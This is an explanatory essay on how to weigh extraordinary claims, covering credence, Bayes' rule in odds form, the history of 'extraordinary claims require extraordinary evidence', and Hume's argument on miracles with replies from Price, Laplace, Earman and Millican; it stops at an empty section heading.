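# Extraordinary Claims: Disbelieve by Default, Suspend Judgement, or Weigh Prior Plausibility?

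## Three ways to meet a surprising claim, and the rule for updating belief

An extraordinary claim is one that a large body of existing evidence counts against, such as the claim that a remedy with no active molecule in it cures a disease, or that some people can sense the future. Philosophers, statisticians and doctors disagree about how a reasonable person should treat such a claim before examining the evidence for it. One answer is disbelief by default, which means holding the claim false until evidence supports it. Another is suspension of judgement, which means considering the question and neither believing nor disbelieving the claim. A third is to base initial confidence on prior plausibility, or how well the claim fits existing knowledge. The question belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. It matters in medicine because patients, doctors and funders often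 have to choose before anyone has run a good trial.

Suppose a company starts selling a bracelet and claims that wearing it cures migraine. The bracelet is a plain metal band with no drug or battery, and nobody has studied it.

A person who disbelieves by default says that the bracelet does not cure migraine. A good trial could overturn that verdict, but it stands until one appears. A person who suspends judgement replies that no trial has shown the bracelet to fail, either, and declines to answer yes or no. A person who weighs prior plausibility first asks how a metal band could affect whatever goes wrong in a migraine, and how similar bracelets did when researchers tried them on other complaints. If there is no known mechanism and the record is poor, this person thinks the claim very unlikely, perhaps a thousand to one against.

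So far the disbeliever and the person who weighs plausibility sound much alike, but they would disagree about a new pill that nobody has yet tried on migraine patients, but that acts on the same target in the body as several drugs that already work. Disbelief by default, in its plain form, and suspension of judgement both treat the pill and the bracelet alike, because neither has a trial to support it. Only someone who weighs plausibility will think the pill far more likely to work than the bracelet before the first patient takes it.

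### Belief, disbelief, suspension and credence

To disbelieve a claim is to believe that it is false. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, treats this as a standard assumption and concentrates on suspension, which is harder to define. Friedman argues that suspending judgement involves an attitude of its own, a kind of settled indecision, and is more than having neither a belief nor a disbelief. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it. Having thought about the question is not enough either, because someone may begin to wonder about it, be interrupted, and forget it. On this account, a person who has never heard of the bracelet has no attitude to it, while a person who suspends judgement may still lean towards one answer.

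In everyday use, "doubt" can mean either disbelief or suspended judgement. Guilielmo (2024), in *Doubt and suspension*, points out that a person who doubts *that* ghosts haunt the house disbelieves it, or nearly does, whereas a person who is in doubt about *whether* they do is neutral.

Belief, disbelief and suspension are all-or-nothing labels, which are too coarse for many purposes. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, the philosopher Michael Titelbaum describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes every day but would not bet it on fusion. If she then reads about new difficulties in reactor design, she may still believe in fusion, but less firmly. Saying only that she "believes" these things leaves out both her greater confidence in the brakes and her loss of confidence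 in fusion.

Philosophers measure confidence in a claim by credence, a degree of belief that runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). By the convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 per cent confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Disbelief, suspension and belief correspond only roughly to the bottom, middle and top of this scale. For example, in a fair lottery with a million tickets, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also to believe that some ticket will win, but these beliefs cannot all be true. It is consistent, however, to have a credence of one in a million that any given ticket will win and a credence of 1 that some ticket will.

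Suspension is hard to place on the scale for another reason. The Rebus Community textbook chapter *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* puts it at around 0.5, using the example of the claim that the number of people now alive is odd. That works for a claim nobody has any information about, but it fits less well with Friedman's person who suspends judgement but leans one way. That person might put the bracelet's chances well under one half and still refuse to call the claim false. In *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, Brössel and Eder still try to explain suspension in terms of credence, but they need two kinds of suspension, weak and strong. So saying "I suspend judgement" about the bracelet does not by itself give a number, even though the number turns out to matter.

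### Belief, evidence, investigation and action

Two people who disagree about the bracelet may be answering different questions. One may be asking what to believe about it now, and the other how much evidence to demand before changing that view. People often argue about this as the "burden of proof". *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* (Pigliucci and Boudry, 2013) separates a burden based on plausibility from one based on the consequences of mistakes.

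Judging a claim to be probably false does not settle whether to spend research money on testing it. A person can think the bracelet almost certainly useless and still favour a trial, if the trial is cheap and many people are already buying the bracelet. The same person might oppose a trial of a far more promising treatment because it would cost too much or put patients at risk.

How to act is a further question. Someone with migraine who thinks the bracelet has one chance in a thousand of working may reasonably wear one that a friend has bought, since it costs nothing and does no harm. With the same credence, it would be foolish to give up an effective drug for it. Pigliucci and Boudry use smoke alarms as an example of errors with unequal consequences. Missing a fire is much worse than responding to a false alarm, so it makes sense to leave the building even if one thinks the cause is burnt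 toast. Philosophers mark this difference by distinguishing theoretical rationality, which concerns how well an attitude represents the world, from practical rationality, which concerns its connection with action.

In practice, belief and willingness to act seem to vary separately. For *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, Thompson and Radell (2021) gave 600 people a short news article about a study of a weight-loss therapy. In some versions the therapy was "psychic reinforcement", an invented treatment in which a therapist sends encouraging messages into the dieter's mind by telepathy. Readers who learned only that the study was in progress put the chance that the therapy would help at 47.8 per cent on average, while those whose article reported a positive result put it at 63.1 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 8 for willingness to try the therapy and recommend it to a friend, the same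 two groups averaged 5.9 and 6.4. Readers who saw a positive result were considerably more confident in the therapy but only slightly more willing to use it, and willingness was already fairly high without that result.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

There is an exact rule for how new evidence should change a credence, and it uses three terms. The prior probability, or prior, is the credence a claim deserves before a given piece of evidence counts. The posterior probability, or posterior, is the credence it deserves afterwards. Both are relative to the evidence, so the posterior after one trial serves as the prior for the next. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians also call it a Bayes factor when it compares two statistical hypotheses.

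The rule is simplest when stated in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of *a* to *b* equal a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*), so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7 in 12 chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) compares using probability to saying that we are two thirds of the way through a journey, and using odds to saying that we have gone twice as far as we have left to go.

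Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, gives the probability of H once E is known:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The same formula holds for the claim's being false, with "not H" in place of H. Divide the first equation by the second and P(E), which is often hard to estimate, cancels out. What remains is

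**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the easiest term to misread. Suppose a trial of the bracelet would come out positive 80 per cent of the time if the bracelet worked, and 8 per cent of the time if it did not. The 8 per cent must cover every way a useless bracelet could yield a good result, including luck, sloppy measurement and cheating. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 8, or 10, which means that it multiplies the odds that the bracelet works by 10, whatever they were before. The mistake is to read this as saying that the bracelet is now ten times more likely to work than not.

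Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 are a probability of just under 0.1 per cent. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 1,000, or 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 per cent. A ratio of 1,000 would raise the prior odds to 1 to 1, and a ratio of 100,000 to 100 to 1. The last column of the table shows the result of the same evidence for somebody who started at even odds.

| Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds, starting from 1 to 1,000 | As a probability | Probability when starting from even odds |
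|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence yet) | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 to 100 | 1% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 99.999% |

A person who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 and has seen the trial, with its ratio of 10, is right to be about ten times as confident as before and still say that the bracelet does not work, because the trial was real evidence but not nearly enough. The same formula applies to a negative result, which has a probability of 20 per cent if the bracelet works and 92 per cent if it does not. That is a ratio of about 0.22, which would lower the starting odds to 1 to 4,600.

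The rule also shows how much evidence is needed. The required likelihood ratio is the odds one wants to reach divided by the odds one has now. Going from odds of 1 to 1,000 to being 90 per cent confident that the bracelet works (odds of 9 to 1) takes a likelihood ratio of 9,000. If trials are independent, their ratios multiply, so several trials together can reach that figure. If one faulty pain questionnaire produced all the good results, repeating the trial adds much less than the multiplication suggests.

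Thompson and Radell use a milder contrast, between an implausible treatment with prior odds of 1 to 99 and a plausible one with prior odds of 2 to 3. They suppose that each passes an equally good study. With a Bayes factor of 3, the probability that the treatment works rises from 1 per cent to about 3 for the implausible treatment, and from 40 per cent to 67 for the plausible one. With a Bayes factor of 20, the probabilities rise to about 17 and 93 per cent. It can therefore be right to accept one treatment and still reject another when their studies have identical results.

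No evidence can shift a prior of exactly 0 or exactly 1. Zero times anything is zero, so a person who gives the bracelet no chance of working will never learn that it works, however good the trials. Someone who starts out certain that it works is equally unable to learn that it doesn't. Pigliucci and Boudry conclude that a low prior does not justify automatic rejection unless it is exactly zero, as it is for a claim that contradicts itself. The bracelet claim does not contradict itself. Anyone who disbelieves by default but also means to listen to evidence must hold a credence above zero.

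### What the rule leaves open

Bayes' rule is a method for revising a prior, but it does not supply one. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, uses a medical test to show how much the conclusion depends on the prior. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9, which raises a patient's probability of being ill from 50 per cent to 90 per cent, but leaves it under 1 per cent if the prior was 1 in 1,000.

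A doctor can often base the prior for a disease on how common it is, but there is no such count for the bracelet. A person's view of it before the trial will rest on earlier evidence about metal, nerves and miracle cures, and interpreting that evidence required a still earlier prior. Titelbaum traces this regress back to what he calls epistemic standards, the way a person turns a body of evidence into degrees of confidence. Philosophers disagree about whether more than one set of these standards can be rational.

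The three stances differ partly in how they set that first number. Disbelieving by default means setting it low for every untested claim, and weighing plausibility means varying it with the claim. Suspending judgement could mean starting at even odds, in which case the table shows that a single result with a ratio of 10 is enough for 91 per cent confidence in the bracelet. It could also mean declining to name a figure, but then the rule can't be applied because there is no starting number to multiply.

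Enough evidence can shrink the disagreement. Titelbaum imagines two investigators with opposite hunches about the mix of black and white balls in an urn. After four draws, two of each colour, their opinions are closer together. The columns of the table also converge, from 1 and 91 per cent after weak evidence to 99 and 99.999 per cent after very strong evidence. The two people's odds still differ by a factor of a thousand at every step, but by the last row the difference would affect hardly any decision. Before the first trial of the bracelet, there is no evidence to bring their opinions together, and the readers who gave telepathic dieting a 48 per cent chance have broken no law of probability.

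## What makes a claim, or the evidence for it, extraordinary

People who think 48 per cent is far too high for telepathic dieting often defend their doubts with the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous without defining "extraordinary", and people who quote it mean different things by the word. On one reading the maxim follows directly from Bayes' rule, but on others it is false or lets a majority dismiss any idea it dislikes.

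### From Laplace to Sagan

The idea is much older than Sagan. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, lists versions from 1708 onwards, several from religious writers. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) gives the example of a critic of the Quakers who in 1824 rejected their women prophets because the women could not work miracles. It also includes a Christian author who used the same standard to defend Christ, arguing in 1895 that his miracles were the extraordinary proof of his extraordinary claims.

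The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace tied the idea to probability. "The more extraordinary the event," he wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), "the greater the need of its being supported by strong proofs." He reasoned that a witness may be lying or mistaken, and that these explanations become more probable as the event becomes less probable. The popular version, in which the weight of evidence must be "proportioned to its strangeness", is a later paraphrase.

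In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote to *Parapsychology Review* that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof". In the letter, which Skepticblog reprints in part, he compares a witness who saw two men shaking hands with one who saw two men floating in the air. The first might be lying and the second telling the truth, but scientists will ask the second for more support, because floating men would force them to rebuild their view of nature. Truzzi later said that he had adapted the line from Hume and Laplace, and that Sagan had turned it into "almost the war cry of some scoffers". Mullins (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found no use of Sagan's wording earlier than the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977.

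Sagan meant his maxim as a condition for accepting a claim, not as a reason to leave it uninvestigated. The geologist David Deming (2016) points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan also wrote in *Broca's Brain* (1979), the book that spread the maxim, that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued".

### Four definitions

Laplace sorted possible events into classes and called an event extraordinary if its class was very small. By this definition, a hundred heads in a row is extraordinary, and so is drawing the only white ball from an urn that also holds 999,999 black ones. Drawing the number 475813 from an urn of a million numbers is just as improbable as drawing the white ball, but it is ordinary because nobody has a reason to set that number apart from the rest.

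Another of his examples helps explain why the classes matter. If some letters on a table spell "Constantinople", we conclude that somebody arranged them. Chance is as likely to produce that order as any other order of the same letters, but a person is far more likely to choose it than the others.

Truzzi's 1978 article *On the Extraordinary* defines something as extraordinary when it is unexpected. Deming objects that "unexpected" is also vague, since what surprises one person may not surprise another. But Truzzi had anticipated this problem and proposed measuring surprise by degree and against current scientific theory. An adult 30 inches tall would amaze most people but would not contradict biological theory. The abominable snowman sounds stranger than telepathy, yet telepathy would challenge psychology far more than a new ape would challenge zoology. Precognition, or sensing the future,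 would be even more extraordinary, because physicists might have to change their ideas about space and time.

Deming takes a stricter definition from Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if people have observed its exact opposite a great many times. The claim that a piece of lead will hang in the air when released is extraordinary because people have watched lead fall countless times. A claim is not extraordinary merely because it is new or because most experts reject it.

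On the Bayesian definition, a claim is extraordinary if its prior probability is very low, so whether it is extraordinary depends on what a person already believes. Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* includes the example of a healing attributed to the Virgin Mary, which will seem much less extraordinary to a Catholic than to someone who thinks nothing exists beyond nature.

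The four definitions agree about levitation but about little else.

| Claim | Unexpected on current theory? | In a very small class? | Do many observations of the exact opposite exist? | Very low prior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person can levitate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unknown species of large ape exists | Somewhat | Depends on how one sorts animals | No | Low, and lower after each failed search |
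| A theory that most experts reject is true | Only if it conflicts with well-supported theory | No clear way to count | No | Depends on why they reject it |
| An impact from space caused the Younger Dryas | Somewhat | Yes, since large impacts are rare | No | Fairly low before anyone examines the rocks |

In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America and caused the Younger Dryas, a cold period that began about 12,900 years ago. Two critics soon called this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Deming thinks they misused the maxim, and lists what the group's supporters had found in sediments of the right age: tiny spheres of glass and carbon, extra iridium, and charred material that suggests widespread fires. Other geologists dispute both the dates and the link to an impact. But Deming is right to distinguish this claim from levitation,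 because large objects have hit the Earth before and another impact would break no known law. The prior is low mainly because such impacts are rare in any given few thousand years.

But Deming's demand for an exact match goes too far in the other direction. He argues that the claim that a heavier-than-air machine could fly was never extraordinary, however many stones people had seen fall, because stones have no engines or wings. He says the same of cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can produce heat in simple apparatus near room temperature. In his view, that claim is extraordinary only if identical experiments have failed many times, and changing even one parameter makes the earlier failures irrelevant.

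By that rule, a man who says he can levitate with a new breathing exercise has not made an extraordinary claim either, since nobody has watched people stay on the ground while doing that exercise. The company that sells the migraine bracelet hasn't made one either. The aeroplane differs from the breathing exercise because wings and engines are known to affect whether something stays in the air. To decide which differences matter, we have to use what we know about how things work, and that means judging prior plausibility.

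The most useful definition therefore combines Deming's with the Bayesian one. An extraordinary claim has a very low prior because a large body of evidence counts against it, including evidence about similar cases, even when the match is inexact. Dropping the requirement for contrary evidence and calling every improbable claim extraordinary raises an old objection.

### The lottery objection

Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's theorem after Bayes died, used a lottery to attack Hume's argument against miracles. When a newspaper prints the winning number, readers believe it, even if the odds against that number were ten million to one. An ordinary newspaper report seems to be good enough evidence for a very improbable claim.

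The philosopher William Lane Craig makes the same point about a news report that a particular person in South Carolina had won a Powerball jackpot, against odds of about 320 million to one. He argues that the evidence for this need not be "enormous or unusual", only much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. He adds that the maxim is trivially true if this is all sceptics mean by "extraordinary", and false if they mean more.

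The arithmetic bears Craig out about the kind of evidence needed, but it also shows how strong the newspaper's evidence is. Suppose that the lottery has ten million numbers, that the paper prints the wrong one once in 1,000 draws, and that its errors spread evenly over all the other numbers. Then:

P(the paper prints this number, given that it won) = 0.999

P(the paper prints this number, given that another won) = 0.001 × 1/9,999,999, or about 1 in 10 billion

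The likelihood ratio is about 10 billion. Multiplying it by prior odds of 1 to 9,999,999 gives posterior odds of 999 to 1, so readers can trust the reported number exactly as much as they trust the paper's lottery results in general. The size of the lottery makes no difference, because adding more numbers lowers the prior for each one and makes any particular misprint rarer by the same factor.

Now suppose a friend who bought one ticket says "I won", and that people who have lost say this one time in 1,000, as a joke or because they misread the ticket. The newspaper has the same error rate, but its errors are spread over ten million numbers, while these errors all produce the same claim. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1,000, and the posterior odds that the friend won are about 1 to 10,000, so it would be sensible to ask to see the ticket.

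Laplace worked through the same contrast with urns. If a witness who deceives one time in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers, the probability that it was is 9/10. If the same witness reports that the one white ball was drawn from an urn with 999 black ones, the probability is 9/1008, or less than 1 per cent. The results differ because a lying witness can choose among 999 false numbers in the first case, but can only say "white" after seeing a black ball in the second.

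A motive has a similar effect. Laplace imagined that the witness had bet on number 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine. The probability that 79 came up then falls from 90 per cent to 7.5 per cent, because the motive makes a false report of 79 much more likely while the chance of drawing 79 stays the same.

### What extraordinary evidence is

Extraordinary evidence is evidence with an extreme likelihood ratio, and even a line in a newspaper can qualify. Deming also denies that it is a special type of evidence, but he measures it by counting. If people have seen lead fall a million times, he says, it would take a million and one observations of floating lead to establish the opposite. Counting gives the wrong answer for the lottery, where one newspaper report outweighs the fact that nearly every ticket loses. It would also let a million retellings of the same rumour outweigh a careful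 experiment.

Since no probability is greater than 1, a likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is false. A useless bracelet had an 8 per cent chance of passing the trial imagined earlier, so the ratio could not exceed 12.5 even if a working bracelet were certain to pass. For the ratio to reach a million, at most one useless bracelet in a million could pass for any reason, including fraud. Recruiting more patients makes a lucky result rarer, but it does not prevent fraud. If one useless bracelet in 1,000 would pass because somebody invented the data, the ratio stays below 1,000 however large the trial is.

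The alternatives to an extraordinary explanation include ordinary causes as well as chance. Truzzi distinguished an extraordinary event from an extraordinary explanation of it, using the example of Lady Wonder, a horse reputed to read minds. He attributed her success to cues that people gave her unknowingly. Her correct answers could be strong evidence against guessing but almost no evidence for telepathy, because a horse that reads body language would also give them.

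Mark Xu, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that enormous likelihood ratios are common in daily life. Someone once asked for his name and he answered "Mark Xu". He puts the prior odds that a person has that name at a generous 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards the questioner would probably have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said the same. If so, his answer had a likelihood ratio of 20 million. Looking up a capital city or doing a sum on a computer can supply similarly strong evidence. Xu warns that people who put explicit numbers on their beliefs may stay too close to the middle of the scale because they don't realise how strong ordinary evidence can be.

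He is right about names, but the argument does not carry over to levitation, and the replies to the post help to show why. One commenter said that if Xu had given his name as "Lee Kuan Yew", Singapore's first prime minister, the answer would have been suspicious. Both names are very rare, but people who give a false name as a joke are much more likely to choose a famous one. The commenter borrows a distinction from the philosopher William MacAskill between claims that are unlikely and claims that are "fishy". An announcement of the winning lottery number is unlikely but not fishy. The claim "I won" is fishy, and so are most reports of miracle cures, because there are many ways people can come to make such claims when they are false.

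In another reply, Marcello Herreshoff argues that everyday evidence is often strong enough to make an unlikely idea worth considering, but much less often strong enough to make it nearly certain. For example, if one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, inspecting a driving licence cannot make anyone more than 99.9 per cent sure of a stranger's name.

Truly extraordinary claims may also start at far lower odds than a claim about someone's name. With prior odds of 1 to 10 billion, even a likelihood ratio of 20 million leaves the odds at 1 to 500. People can also easily overestimate the ratio. Xu suggests that a trader might readily find enough evidence to be 50 per cent sure of being in the top 1 per cent, which takes a ratio of about 100. In reply to a reader who thought one excellent year would be enough, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, said that markets behave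 in much the same way for long periods, so a strategy that happens to suit one such period can do well all year and then turn out to be average. Even hundreds of profitable trades in that year are therefore close to a single piece of evidence.

### Does the maxim protect orthodoxy?

Deming mainly objects to how people use the maxim. He says they quote it without explanation to discredit research on anomalies, or any claim outside the mainstream. Meanwhile, people accept ordinary claims too easily. He cites a large project to repeat published psychology experiments, in which only 47 per cent of the original effect sizes fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the new data). Using the maxim to shield findings like these from competition would slow science down, and some ideas that experts once rejected turned out to be true.

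A Bayesian can accept much of this. The same standard of evidence applies to every claim, but a claim with a lower prior needs stronger evidence to meet it. Truzzi reports that parapsychologists often point out that their controls are stricter than those in most of experimental psychology. He answers "Of course!", because telepathy is a more extraordinary claim than most of what psychologists test. A high prior also doesn't make a sloppy study good. A critic who calls an idea extraordinary should explain what the evidence against it is. Disagreement from most experts justifies a low prior only to the extent that they have good reasons for disagreeing.

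Starting every claim at fifty-fifty would not be fairer. In 1978, in the first issue of Zetetic Scholar, the journal Truzzi edited, Laurent Beauregard used Bayes' theorem to compare a sceptic with a believer. He assumed that the evidence was certain to appear if the paranormal claim was true. A sceptic with a prior of 1 in 1,000, who generously grants that the same evidence had only an even chance of appearing if the claim was false, ends up at about 1 in 500. A believer who starts at one half does much better with good evidence, and is still at one half even if fraud or error was certain to produce the same evidence. As Beauregard notes, the worst that can happen to the claim is a failure to confirm it. He thought that some sceptical bias was compatible with objectivity, as long as it was not so strong that no evidence could overcome it.

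This defends the maxim better than it defends the people who use it, because those who set the prior are often the ones whose views are under threat. Truzzi was amazed that a leading critic of the paranormal thought parapsychology more reasonable than the work of Michel Gauquelin, who reported correlations between people's careers and the positions of the planets when they were born. Truzzi thought that these correlations threatened no important theory, since Gauquelin proposed no cause for them, and that the critic was marking them down for their association with astrology. The critic could have replied that such a correlation, if real, would need a cause, and that nothing in astronomy or biology suggests one.

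## Testimony for unlikely events, and the rival explanations of error and fraud

Anyone who rejects a report like Gauquelin's must suppose that something went wrong in producing it. Most people learn of the evidence for an extraordinary claim from a witness, a newspaper or a journal, so they must compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that someone is mistaken or lying. The Scottish philosopher David Hume based his essay "Of Miracles" (1748) on that comparison, and his critics soon turned it into a problem in probability.

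### Hume's argument and his maxim

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, Hume starts from the premise that experience is our only guide to matters of fact, and that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence". When experience has been uniform, as with lead falling, it gives us what he calls a "proof", meaning a very strong argument from experience rather than a mathematical demonstration. Mixed experience gives us only a "probability".

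He adds that testimony gets its authority from experience. We trust witnesses because their reports have usually matched the facts, and we trust them less when they are few, contradict one another or have something to gain. When a witness reports an unusual event, our experience of honest witnesses conflicts with our experience of how things normally happen, which makes the testimony somewhat weaker evidence.

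A miracle is the extreme case. Hume defines it as a violation of a law of nature, and uniform experience establishes such laws. The proof against a miracle is therefore as complete as any argument from experience can be, and even excellent testimony could only set one proof against another. Hume concludes that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the miracle itself. If a man says he saw a dead person come back to life, Hume asks whether the resurrection would be a greater miracle than the man lying or being mistaken, and rejects the greater miracle.

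In the second half of the essay, Hume argues that no actual testimony has met this standard. He says no miracle in history has had enough witnesses of unquestioned good sense, education and integrity. People also enjoy surprise and wonder, and believers may lie for a holy cause. He allows for exceptions outside religion. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth went dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, he would believe it. But if the whole English court swore that Queen Elizabeth had died and returned to the throne a month after her burial, he would conclude that she had faked her death.

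The maxim is easier to assess in symbols. Let *m* be the probability of the miracle before anyone reports it, and *f* the probability that the witness gives a false answer. Millican (2017), in *Hume's Maxim against Miracles*, works out what follows if *f* is the same whatever happened:

P(the miracle happens and the witness reports it) = *m* × (1 − *f*)

P(no miracle happens and the witness reports one) = *f* × (1 − *m*)

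A true report is more probable than a false one when *m*(1 − *f*) is greater than *f*(1 − *m*), which simplifies to *m* > *f*. So the testimony makes the miracle more likely than not exactly when a false answer is less probable than the miracle, as Hume said.

Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, illustrates this with a genetic test, similar to the medical test in Titelbaum's example. If one person in a million has the condition and the test is wrong one time in 1,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of having it. Many people would trust the result because the test is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this mistake the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with implicitly identifying it.

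The maxim fails when there are several ways to be mistaken, as in the newspaper's lottery report. Millican's smaller version is a prize draw with four possible outcomes and evenly spread errors. In that case, the maxim requires testimony three times as reliable as necessary.

Millican therefore replaces the general error rate with the probability that someone would falsely report *this particular event*. By Bayes' rule, a report makes the miracle more likely than not only if

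P(report given no miracle) × (1 − *m*) < P(report given miracle) × *m*

Suppose the miracle is less probable than a failure to report it when it happens. Then P(report given miracle) is less than 1 − *m*, and the condition can hold only if P(report given no miracle) is less than *m*. The revised maxim is sound, but applying it requires knowing how often people falsely report resurrections or miracle cures. That is a question for history and psychology, so the second half of Hume's essay matters more than the first, which he thought contained his decisive argument.

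### Price's reply and the rule of succession

Richard Price answered Hume in 1767, arguing that uniform experience never amounts to certainty. He asks us to imagine a solid object of unknown construction that has landed on the same face in a million throws. We should expect that face again, but we can't be certain of it, and we have no reason to think that the object will never land on another. The philosopher of science John Earman reprints Price's reply in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) and largely sides with him.

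The rule of succession puts a number on this. Suppose an outcome has the same unknown chance *p* on every trial, and that before the first trial all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally probable. If the outcome has occurred in all of *n* trials, the probability that it will occur in the next one is

∫*p*ⁿ⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫*p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

The probability of an exception is therefore 1/(*n* + 2), or about one in a million after Price's million throws. The mathematician Charles Babbage used this reasoning in 1838 to put the odds against a resurrection at 200 billion to 1. This prior is very low but not zero, so testimony could in principle overcome it.

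Earman adds that science would suffer if uniform experience gave certainty. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and have never confirmed that one decayed. If that record made it certain that protons never decay, experiments to look for decay would be pointless, and no result could count as evidence for it.

But the rule of succession has odd consequences of its own. After *n* trials that all follow a pattern, the probability that the next *r* will also follow it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *r* + 1). A million uniform throws therefore give only about an even chance of another million without an exception, and no chance of an endless run. By this rule, every law of nature is sure to fail eventually, however well it has held up so far.

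The trouble arises because an evenly spread prior gives no weight to the possibility that *p* is exactly 1. Suppose someone gives 1 per cent credence to a strict law and spreads the other 99 per cent evenly. A strict law was certain to produce a million uniform results, whereas the evenly spread alternative had about one chance in a million of producing them. The odds of the law therefore rise from 1 to 99 to about 10,000 to 1, and the probability of an exception on the next trial falls from one in a million to about one in 10 billion. The two priors give answers that differ by a factor of 10,000 after the same million throws, so the figure of 1/(*n* + 2) depends on the choice of prior as well as on experience.

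The rule also treats the past cases as known facts, although most of what we know about the dead staying dead comes from other people. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) instead models every past case as a report. A long run of uniform reports then shows both that exceptions are rare and that witnesses are reliable, since careless witnesses would have reported an exception by mistake. These two effects cancel out, so a single report of an exception raises the probability that it happened to about one half, however long the run.

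That result depends on assuming that people are as likely to report an ordinary event wrongly as an extraordinary one. This is hard to accept, because extraordinary reports attract more attention, which gives people a reason to invent them. Palonen also argues that a few known false reports make little difference. With three of them, the probability falls to about 0.2. But when the record is long enough, the model gives a probability of 1/(*k* + 2), where *k* is the number of known false reports. Fifty would therefore lower it to about 0.02, and the history of miracles contains far more than fifty.

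### The Indian prince

Hume's critics asked whether his argument implied that people in hot countries should not believe in ice. John Locke had told a story about a king of Siam who refused to believe a Dutch ambassador's account of frozen water. In response, Hume added an Indian prince to the 1750 edition. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly" when he rejected the first reports of frost, and would naturally need very strong testimony to change his mind. But freezing is not a miracle, because the prince had never seen water in a cold climate, so the reports did not contradict his experience.

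Earman replies that the prince could not have known that temperature mattered. Every new case differs from earlier ones in some respect, and we have to learn from experience which differences matter. Deming's demand for observations of the exact opposite ran into the same difficulty with the breathing exercise. Pooling everyone's experience does not solve the problem either, because if humans first lived in hot parts of Africa, there was a time when nobody had seen ice.

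Earman suggests that the prince could have reasoned by analogy instead. He had presumably seen steam condense and molten metal harden as they cooled, which would justify giving frozen water some small probability before any traveller mentioned it. Analogies can be stretched, though, and Earman admits that a believer might compare resurrection to recovery from a catatonic state. The prince was right to start with a low credence, but he should have raised it if many travellers with no reason to lie told him that water freezes.

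### Is the maxim trivial?

Earman thinks Hume's argument is either false or empty. It is false if Hume assigns miracles a probability of zero, for the same reason that it would be wrong to rule out proton decay. If Hume means only that we should believe in a miracle when it is more probable than not, given the testimony and everything else we know, the argument is empty because his opponents already agreed with that.

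Millican (2013) calls Earman's account of the maxim "somewhat uncharitable", and his later paper explains that Hume was proposing a method for estimating separately how unlikely the event is and how unlikely it is that testimony of that kind would be false, then comparing the two. This method gives the wrong answer for a prize draw with four outcomes, so the maxim can hardly be trivially true. This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it requires admitting that the maxim is mistaken.

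Price wrongly claimed that if honest witnesses are wrong one time in ten, their testimony gives odds of 9 to 1 to whatever they report, however improbable it was beforehand. Laplace's urn with one white ball is a counterexample, since such a witness's report of white was almost certainly false. Price also imagined a newspaper that is right in two thirds of its reports of uncommon events, such as the birth of triplets, and said that we should believe each report at odds of 2 to 1. Those odds are correct, but only because the two-thirds rate he assumed already takes into account how rare the events are. A newspaper can reach that rate for triplets only if it falsely reports them even less often than they are born.

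Millican raises another problem for Hume. Counting ordinary deaths doesn't address a Christian's belief in the resurrection of Jesus, because the Christian agrees that dead people normally stay dead and believes that God made an exception. Millican finds it more telling that people have reported huge numbers of miracles in support of conflicting religions, and that none has clearly survived critical scrutiny where anyone could check it.

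### What independent witnesses add

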